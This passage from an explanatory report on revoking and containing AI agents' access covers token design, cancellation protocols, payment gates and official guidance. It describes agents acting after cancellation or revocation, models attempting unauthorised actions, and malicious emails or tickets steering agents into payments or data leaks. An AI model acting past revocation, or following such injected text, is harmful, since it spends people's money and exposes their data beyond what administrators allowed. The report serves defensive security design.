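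In a harder test, two open-weight models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, each received eight batches of eight events and rewrote their own notes after each batch, within a limit of 1,024 tokens. Each model then received notice of one more revocation and had to decide whether an action was still allowed.

| What the model had when it decided | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | 57 of 96 pairs | 61 of 96 pairs |
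| The full history | 90 of 96 | 86 of 96 |
| An exact record of current grants | 94 of 96 | 88 of 96 |

The exact record always fitted within the same 1,024 tokens, so the notes did not fail for lack of space. Sometimes a model kept a grant but dropped the earlier one it depended on. In other cases the notes were good enough, but the model still answered wrongly. When grants had expired, Gemma's notes passed the researchers' checks for 30 of 32 pairs, but its answers were right for only 15 of those 30.

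These tests were small and used invented histories, and newer models may do better. But even an error rate of a few percent is too high for access control.

Choi and colleagues also compared two ways of handling a model's wrong decisions. Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions in each of two separate runs of 128 episodes. All eight went ahead when the permission check was only advice, but in the other run a program outside the model checked each action against a trusted record and blocked all eight. Qwen's judgement was no better in that run, and it got no pairs right in either.

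### Cancelling is only a request

Even a perfect record of who has authority does not stop work that is already under way. Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) or give each other tasks through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), and both let a caller request cancellation. According to *Airlock* (2026), a paper on containing misbehaving agents, an agent asked to cancel an A2A task attempts to do so, "but success is not guaranteed", and the receiver of an MCP cancellation request "is not obligated to actually stop the work". A2A also has no command to cancel everything, so an operator has to list the tasks and cancel them one at a time.

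The frameworks that run agents have a similar problem. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six of them with small programs that used no language model. Khan cancelled each run when a tool was about to cause an outside effect. In all six frameworks, the effect could still happen after the framework had reported the run as cancelled.

The outcome depended on details that an administrator would be unlikely to notice. In the five Python frameworks, the late effects came from tools running on a separate thread, which the framework could not interrupt. In three of those frameworks, Khan also tested tools written to pause and check for cancellation, and they stopped properly. In the JavaScript framework, even tools written that way kept running. These tests show that late effects can happen, but not how often.

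### A booking that survives revocation

Suppose the company also has a purchasing agent, which runs on its own machine with its own credential. One afternoon the following happens:

1. At 5:00, the sales assistant asks an outside booking service to hold a restaurant for a customer dinner until midnight.
2. It puts a message in a queue, telling the purchasing agent to confirm the booking at 6:00 and pay a $2,000 deposit.
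3. At 5:30, an administrator discovers that a malicious email misled the assistant and that nobody wants the dinner. The administrator cancels the task, revokes the tokens behind it and checks that the assistant's process has exited.
4. At 6:00, the purchasing agent reads the message and pays.

Everything the administrator did at 5:30 worked, but the payment still went through because the purchasing agent needed only the message, not the assistant's token or process.

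Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a case with the same structure. They point out that shutting down the purchasing agent is not a good answer either, because other teams may have sent it legitimate orders. The administrator needs to stop only the payment that came from the assistant.

What revocation can still achieve depends on how far the work has got, as Zhou and Zhang explain. Applied to the assistant's work for Priya, their stages look like this:

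| What has already happened | What revoking access does | What else the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant has not yet read the guest list | Prevents it from reading the list | Nothing |
| It has a copy of the list | Prevents further reads, but leaves the copy | Control where the copy can go |
| It has sent the booking request | Does not cancel the request | Ask the booking service to cancel |
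| The request timed out, and nobody knows if it succeeded | Prevents another attempt | Ask the booking service what happened |
| It has emailed the list to an outsider | Nothing: the outsider has it | Deal with the consequences |

The timeout is the most awkward case. Until the booking service answers, the company should treat the $2,000 as possibly spent. Otherwise another agent might spend the same money.

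Many services can recognise a repeated request if it carries the same identifier as the original, which stops an ordinary program from booking twice. But an AI agent might change the request after a timeout, for example by asking for 18 seats instead of 20 or trying another restaurant, and the service would treat that as a new booking.

### Stopping old work at every service

Zhu and Wang propose a way to establish that one source of authority can't cause anything new to happen. They call this state *root-scoped quiescence*. For the restaurant booking, it would work roughly as follows:

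1. **Retire the authority.** A permanent ledger gives the authority behind Priya's task a version number. The administrator raises it from 1 to 2, and from then on no agent can issue or pass on permissions under version 1. The same step fixes the list of services to check and of messages already sent.
2. **Block it at each service.** Every service on the list adopts a rule to refuse anything that relies on version 1. If it accepted something before the rule took effect, it records this but does not undo it.
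3. **Account for messages in transit.** Every message has its own identifier. Some program on the list must have accepted it, or a service must have refused it, or it must have expired.
4. **Give a verdict.** The old authority is *quiescent* if all the evidence is there, and *not quiescent* if something is still running. If evidence is missing, the verdict is *indeterminate*, however long the administrator waits.

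The third step is necessary because separate reports can all be true and still miss a message in transit. The queue may report that it is empty just after sending a message, and the purchasing agent may report that it has no work just before the message arrives.

Work that also has another source of authority can continue, but it needs a new decision. If the finance team has separately authorised the same payment, the purchasing agent must get a new decision for exactly that payment, based only on finance's authority. If the payment needed approval from both Priya and finance, finance's approval alone isn't enough, and the work has to stop.

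To test the design, Zhu and Wang wrote a worker program that scheduled an action, acknowledged a cancellation and then attempted the action anyway. They varied what else happened in between:

| What happened after the worker scheduled the action | Runs | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancellation, and the authority retired | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancellation, the authority retired, and a block at the service | 2 | Rejected in both |
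| The same, followed by a restart of the ledger | 1 | Rejected |
| The same, with an attempt by a process that had opened the ledger before the authority was retired | 1 | Rejected |

The action was the same kind each time, so the comparison supports the claim that the block at the service is what stops it. Retiring the authority in a central ledger was not enough to stop it.

These runs were among 17 cases, all of which came out as the researchers had specified in advance. A separate checking program also rejected all 44 records that they had deliberately falsified. But everything ran locally, and the "service" was part of the test software. The researchers did not test token revocation or process exit, but argued from how they work that neither would be enough. The results show that the program follows its design, but they don't establish that a company could use it.

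The biggest obstacle is that every service that could carry out the old work has to cooperate. Each must be on the list, enforce the block and report truthfully on everything it accepted. If the booking service offers no way to block old requests or check on them, the verdict stays indeterminate. I expect this of most outside services today, since they have no particular reason to support another company's version numbers.

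The company could still get much of the benefit by checking payments itself. If every payment has to pass through a gateway the company runs, and each queued message carries its task's identifier, the gateway can refuse payments for cancelled tasks. That would have stopped the payment at 6:00, and the booking service would have released the restaurant at midnight.

Khan built a gate of this kind and tested it with all six agent frameworks. It stopped every late effect that had appeared in the earlier tests and added about a millisecond to each write in a set of simulated customer-service tasks. It works only if agents cannot reach outside services without going through the gate. A purchasing agent that keeps the company's card details, for example, could bypass the gate and make a payment.

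### Limiting what nobody can undo

Revocation can't reverse a payment or recall an email, so it helps to limit such actions before the work starts. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) tests a system that sets such limits. The system reduces how much harm an agent can do before somebody revokes its access, but it doesn't revoke access itself.

The system gives each session a set of permissions and several budgets, including one for irreversible actions. When an agent delegates, the new agent can only receive the same permissions or fewer, and the amount already spent carries over. The system also keeps a history of the session, so it can forbid combinations of actions that are harmless separately, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an external email. A program outside the language model makes all these checks.

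Muruaga ran 99 test cases with chains of two to eight delegations, and the system made the expected decision in all of them. In another test, an agent with a budget of two transfers attempted three, and the system enforced the limit. Muruaga also inserted malicious tool calls directly into AgentDojo tasks to simulate an attacker with full control of the model. No attempt to send data out succeeded with the system in place, compared with 75–100% without it, depending on the type of task and the channel.

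This protection lowered the agents' task completion rate by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions.

The history covers only one session, so an attacker can still read a file in one session and send it in another. The system also can't detect a harmful action that is within the agent's permissions and breaks no combination rule. In a different set of tests, 60.4% of attacks aimed at direct harm still succeeded, mostly for this reason.

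A budget of one payment per task would not have saved the company's $2,000, because the deposit was the first payment. Requiring approval might have prevented the loss. In Muruaga's system, an action with a high enough risk score needs a single-use approval that covers only that exact action and expires. The administrator had known since 5:30 that nobody wanted the dinner, and could have refused if the purchasing agent had needed approval at 6:00.

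## How should the credential and the revocation unit be chosen?

An authorization server can revoke only what it tracks separately, so the company has to choose the credential and the revocation unit together, while it is still designing the agent. Approval steps need the same forethought, since approval at 6:00 could have stopped the restaurant deposit only if the company had already built in that step.

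### Five questions

The company can ask five questions about each task, in this order:

1. Whose authority does the task need? Priya's question about her contracts needs hers, so the records service has to know who she is. That calls for a user-delegated or on-behalf-of credential. A job that compares all the company's invoices with its bank payments needs no particular person's authority, so a machine credential fits better. Sometimes the people who see the answer matter too. South describes a chief financial officer who has an agent answer questions in a shared chat channel. The agent acts with the officer's permissions, so it could reveal salaries to everyone there. Such an agent should use only data that everyone in the channel may see. Two of the invented company's salespeople have no customers in common, so the assistant could show no customer records in a channel they share.
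2. Will the user be there? If so, the assistant can work from the user's current session and doesn't have to store anything long-lived. If not, something on a server has to keep getting tokens, and a thief can steal it. South's example is an agent that spends days or weeks setting up a new employee's laptop, accounts and benefits. South would give it a lasting identity of its own, separate from the manager who started the task, but warns that this identity would be a high-value target. The company should therefore keep long-lived credentials for tasks that really do run unattended.
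3. What would one theft yield? The answer includes anything the credential can be used to obtain, such as sign-in links in a mailbox. This question comes before the ones about revocation because revoking a credential can't recover data that a thief has already copied.
4. What would the company have to stop? The list includes the stolen credential, any tokens the thief could get with it, access that the agent passed on, and queued work. Whatever the company leaves off the list may keep running.
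5. How much legitimate work would stop with it? If the answer is 400 people, an administrator may hesitate while the thief keeps copying. The company should then go back and split the credential into smaller ones.

### A rule for the revocation unit

The revocation unit must cover everything the attacker may hold and stop as little else as possible. This rule is an inference from the thefts and revocations described earlier, and none of the official guidance discussed below states it.

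For such a unit to exist when the company needs it, the company has to separate its credentials in advance, along the lines where it expects a compromise:

| Likely compromise | What the attacker may hold | What to separate in advance |
|---|---|---|
| A token ends up in a log file | one token | sessions, with an identifier in each token |
| Someone breaks into a machine | its key and its users' tokens | machines, with a record of whose tokens each one holds |
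| A malicious document misleads the agent | whatever the agent can use during that task | tasks, with no token shared between two of them |
| Someone breaks into an outside vendor | every connection the vendor stores | vendors, each with its own registration and account |
| Someone steals a signing key | tokens in the name of anyone the key covers | customers or departments, each with its own signing key |

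Separate names aren't enough if the secrets are stored together. The company could register 400 clients, one for each salesperson, but a thief who found all 400 secrets in one file could act as any of those clients.

The closest official advice concerns signing keys. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025), draft guidance for federal agencies from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would require each signing key to cover the smallest reasonable group, such as a single customer, and not to work outside it. It also recommends replacing keys with a wider reach sooner, after at most 30 days if a cloud provider's customers share the key, compared with three months if the key serves one customer.

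The same draft describes a case in which separation failed. Foreign attackers stole a signing key that should have worked only in a vendor's commercial service. The vendor's systems didn't validate tokens properly, so the attackers could also use the key to forge tokens for government mailboxes. They took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. Separating credentials therefore helps only if every service that accepts them enforces the boundary.

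### When the larger unit costs less

The attacker "may hold" a great many things, and the company can't shut everything down on every suspicion. For each possible unit, it can estimate a total cost:

*C* = *p* × *H* + *W*

Here *p* is the chance that the thief still has access after the revocation, *H* is the harm the thief would do with that access, and *W* is the loss from the legitimate work that the revocation interrupts.

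Suppose a thief has copied a file containing Priya's subject token from the third machine. The logs don't show what else the thief took. The security team thinks there is an 89% chance that the thief has only Priya's token, a 10% chance that they have the tokens of all 40 users on that machine, and a 1% chance that they have those of all 400 salespeople. Each record the thief reads costs the company $2, and each person the company interrupts costs it $20 in lost time. All these figures are invented.

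| What the company revokes | Expected harm from access left alive | Work interrupted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya's session | 10% × $39,000 + 1% × $399,000 = $7,890 | $20 | $7,910 |
| The third machine and its 40 sessions | 1% × $360,000 = $3,600 | $800 | $4,400 |
| The whole client | $0 | $8,000 | $8,000 |

Revoking the whole machine's access is the best choice, even though the thief most likely has only Priya's token and 39 people will probably stop work unnecessarily.

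Comparing the costs for a single salesperson gives the same answer more quickly. Leaving a thief with one salesperson's access costs $1,000 (500 records at $2 each), and interrupting that salesperson costs $20, so cutting someone off is worthwhile if the chance that the thief has their token is above 20/1,000, or 2%. The chance is 11% for the other 39 people on the third machine, who should be cut off, and 1% for the 360 people on other machines, who should not. If the team found signs of a wider break-in and raised that 1% to 3%, it should revoke the whole client.

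A company that makes it easy to sign in again can therefore revoke on weaker suspicions. If an interruption cost $5 instead of $20, the threshold would fall to 0.5%, and the company should revoke the whole client straight away.

The formula's weakness is that it depends on an estimate of *H*, which should include only harm that a revocation can still prevent. That harm shrinks as the thief copies more data. If only $100 of it per person remained, the threshold would rise to 20%, and the formula would favour ending only Priya's session. That choice would be hard to defend if the thief could also delete records or send email as the other 39 people. A team that can't estimate such harm should lean towards the larger unit, especially when the only disruption is that people have to sign in again.

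### What the published guidance recommends

Kasselman and colleagues choose the credential mainly by whose authority the agent uses. They recommend the authorization code grant when a user delegates access, while an agent acting for itself can use the client credentials grant. In both cases, they want the agent to identify itself with a short-lived credential instead of a fixed secret. A tool that has to call a further service should exchange the token it received for a new one. They don't explain how to choose a revocation unit.

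Their draft is partly vendors' advice. The authors work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta, most of which sell identity or security products. Another vendor, WorkOS, supported South's paper for the OpenID Foundation by contributing the author's time. These companies benefit if customers build on standards their products support, though the standards are public and other companies can implement them too.

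Security agencies from five countries give the most cautious advice, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They want each agent to have its own identity and keys, and services to refuse any agent or key missing from a trusted register. They would let agents delegate without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted what. Their examples of excessive access are a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

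The agencies also say organisations should use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out the sales assistant, which handles customer data. A company that deploys such an assistant anyway can still follow the agencies' advice on separate identities.

NIST has not yet published a detailed guide for agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked for comments on a possible project. According to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, they received more than 600 formal responses. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and still invites more. (SI, for "Super Intelligence", is the US administration's term for AI.)

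The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, has a Top 10 list of risks for AI agents, with ways to reduce each one. Otsuka and colleagues find the list useful for orientation but say it doesn't prescribe access controls that a company could implement directly. The list could help answer the third question above, about what a theft would yield, but it doesn't settle which credential to use.

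### Should an agent ever use only the user's identity?

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post that draws on public comments, argues that each agent needs its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. South wants to replace impersonation with delegation that names both the user and the agent. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* calls for standard ways to bind an agent to the person who authorised it.

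Their main argument is accountability, but revocation is another reason. An administrator who can't tell the agent from Priya can stop the agent only by stopping her too.

This advice is hard to follow for an agent that works through a web browser or runs on Priya's laptop under her own account. South points out that an agent clicking through a website bypasses the controls built for programs, and the site can hardly tell it from the user. For agents on a laptop, NIST suggests a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment that limits what the agent can touch. A sandbox can limit the damage, but it doesn't let the website block the agent without also blocking Priya.

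### Combining a machine identity with a user's delegation

A combined design uses both identities. The agent proves which program it is with its own key, and the user's delegation limits what it can do. Its rights are

*S* ∩ *U* ∩ *M*

where, as before, *S* is the token's scope, *U* is the user's rights and *M* is what the administrator allows that agent. Unlike a plain machine credential, the agent's key opens nothing until a user delegates access.

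Suppose the company gives each of its 10 machines a key and sets *M* for the third machine to the customers of its own 40 users. If the records service checks both identities:

- Priya's token, presented by the third machine, opens her 500 records.
- The same token, presented by the seventh machine, opens nothing.
- The third machine's key, without a user's token, opens nothing.
- An attacker who controls the third machine can still read 20,000 records, because both the key and the tokens are there.

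The combined design also gives the administrator two separate revocation units. The administrator can end Priya's grant, which stops the assistant for her on every machine, or disable the third machine's key, which stops the assistant on that machine for everyone. This design requires more administration. When Priya moves to the seventh machine, a person or program has to add her customers to that machine's *M*, or the assistant will find nothing for her.

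### Three designs

The table applies the five questions to three agents the invented company might build. The token lifetimes in it are judgements. NIST's draft on tokens recommends that access tokens generally last at most an hour, and less where the risk is higher.

| | Personal mail assistant | Nightly reconciliation job | Support system with several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | user-delegated, combined with the assistant's own key | machine credential, with no stored secret | on-behalf-of, with a separate identity for each agent |
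| Scope | read mail and save drafts in one mailbox | read payments and invoices, write one report | one customer's account, and only the actions that agent performs |
| Life | 10 minutes; refresh token 30 days | 10 minutes, issued only from 2:00 to 2:30 a.m. | 5 minutes; a single use for refunds |
| Revocation unit | the user's grant | the job's identity | one ticket or one agent |
| Fallback | withdraw the assistant's approval for the whole company | remove the job's rights at each service | block all refunds and bookings at a gateway |

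### A personal mail assistant

Priya wants an assistant that sorts her mail and drafts replies, including overnight. It must act with her authority, sometimes while she is away, so it needs a refresh token that works only with the assistant's own key.

The assistant can't send anything. A malicious email might trick it into drafting a message that contains Priya's customer list, but she would have to send the message herself. If the mail service doesn't let her grant permission to save drafts without also granting permission to send them, the assistant can show her the text to copy instead.

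The right unit to revoke is her grant, because every session opens the same mailbox. If the stolen token came from her laptop's session, ending only her phone's session would leave the thief with access. The company should revoke the grant even on a weak suspicion, because she can approve the assistant again in about a minute, while a thief who stays in the mailbox may collect sign-in links for other services.

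The mail provider may refuse to revoke the token, as Google did with some tokens after the Composio theft. An administrator can then withdraw the company's approval of the assistant, which stops the assistant for all 400 people.

The costs are modest:

- Each person sees about one approval screen a month, when the refresh token expires.
- If all 400 people's assistants run around the clock, the authorization server renews about 40 tokens a minute. Tokens that last an hour would reduce this to about seven.
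- The server keeps one grant record for each person.
- An old mail server may accept only a password. The company should leave such a mailbox unconnected, because whoever gets the password can do everything Priya can. NIST's post calls sharing credentials a bad idea "in all contexts".

### A nightly reconciliation job

A company might have an agent compare the day's bank payments with its invoices at 2 a.m. and list any that don't match. If the agent used an accountant's delegated token, the logs would show the accountant working at 2 a.m., and the job might fail when the accountant left the company. A plain machine credential avoids both problems. Kasselman and colleagues also accept machine credentials for agents that act on their own behalf, and NIST's wording allows an agent's identity to be tied to a system instead of a person.

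Since no user's rights limit the job, the administrator has to keep its permissions narrow and name someone to review them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest separate roles for agents that read and agents that act. The nightly job would then only write its report, and a separate program would correct the accounts in the morning, after an accountant had approved each change.

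The company should disable the job's identity, not just one of its tokens, because a thief who can get one token by posing as the job can probably get another. A missed run usually costs little, since the job can catch up the following night. If a late report costs $100 and a thief could do $50,000 of damage, the company should disable the job once the chance of theft reaches 0.2%. The last night before the company closes its annual accounts might be an exception.

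Disabling the identity prevents new tokens from being issued, but the thief may already have one that works for another 10 minutes. As a fallback, an administrator can remove the job's rights at the bank and the invoice service, which blocks the token at its next use if those services check rights on every request.

The job needs no consent prompts and only about six tokens a night, three for each service. The company should record who owns the job, what it does and when it should run, so that a request for a token at noon sets off an alarm.

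The bank may support only a static API key. South suggests a gateway for older services like this. The job presents its short-lived token to the gateway, which checks it and then calls the bank with the key. The job never receives the key, and an administrator can cut off the job without replacing the key. If the key leaks, the company has to replace it, which interrupts every program that uses it. The company should ask the bank for a separate, read-only key for this job. It also has to protect the gateway, which is as attractive a target as a token vault.

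### A support system with several agents

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that sorts customers' support requests and looks up their accounts. The organisation running the agent adds another company's scheduling component and gives that component broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. Because the agent still relies on old access decisions, the attacker can use sensitive account functions and then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

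Suppose the invented company builds a similar system. A triage agent reads each ticket and calls an account agent, a billing agent and an outside supplier's scheduling agent, which calls the supplier's calendar. Customers sign in before they open a ticket, so the triage agent can exchange the customer's token for a separate one for each agent it calls. Somebody who writes in without signing in hasn't delegated any access, so the system should give them only general answers.

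This system needs two revocation units because two kinds of compromise are likely:

- A malicious ticket may mislead the agents. The administrator cancels that ticket, and the server revokes every token that carries its number. Other customers notice nothing.
- An attacker may break into the supplier. The administrator disables the scheduling agent and revokes every token it received or passed on, for all tickets. Customers can't book visits for a while, but they can still ask about their accounts.

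If nobody can tell which agent the attacker controls, the company's fallback is to block all refunds and bookings at a gateway that those requests must pass through. The agents can keep answering questions, but the attacker may still be able to read customers' data. If that is a serious risk, the company has to shut down the whole system.

At 2,000 tickets a day and four exchanges a ticket, the authorization server makes 8,000 exchanges a day, or about 17 a minute over eight hours. A shared machine credential with five-minute tokens would need only 96. The server can easily handle 8,000, but the company also has to record each exchange with its ticket, its agent and the token it came from. Building and testing this record-keeping is the largest part of the work in this design.

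Token formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits would avoid many of these exchanges, because an agent can make a copy of its token with narrower access and pass it on without contacting the server. But South says there is no clear way to make a revocation reach copies that agents have already passed on. For a system that includes an outside supplier, the extra exchanges seem worthwhile.

Customers see no prompts after signing in. If an employee must approve large refunds, and 5% of tickets involve one, employees face 100 approvals a day. NIST's post compares such prompts to an attack in which criminals send login requests until the victim accepts one without thinking. The company can reduce the number of approvals by letting small refunds through automatically, with a limit of one per ticket. South recommends limiting the number of operations this way because the limit holds even when a revocation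 arrives late.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest having several agents approve moderate-risk actions, and a person as well for high-risk ones. That may help if one agent malfunctions, but it is a weaker defence against a malicious ticket because the same text may mislead every agent that reads it.

The supplier, too, may accept only a static key. The gateway can still block new bookings for a cancelled ticket, but the supplier can't tell which ticket an existing booking came from. The company must keep its own list of bookings and ask the supplier to cancel the unwanted ones.
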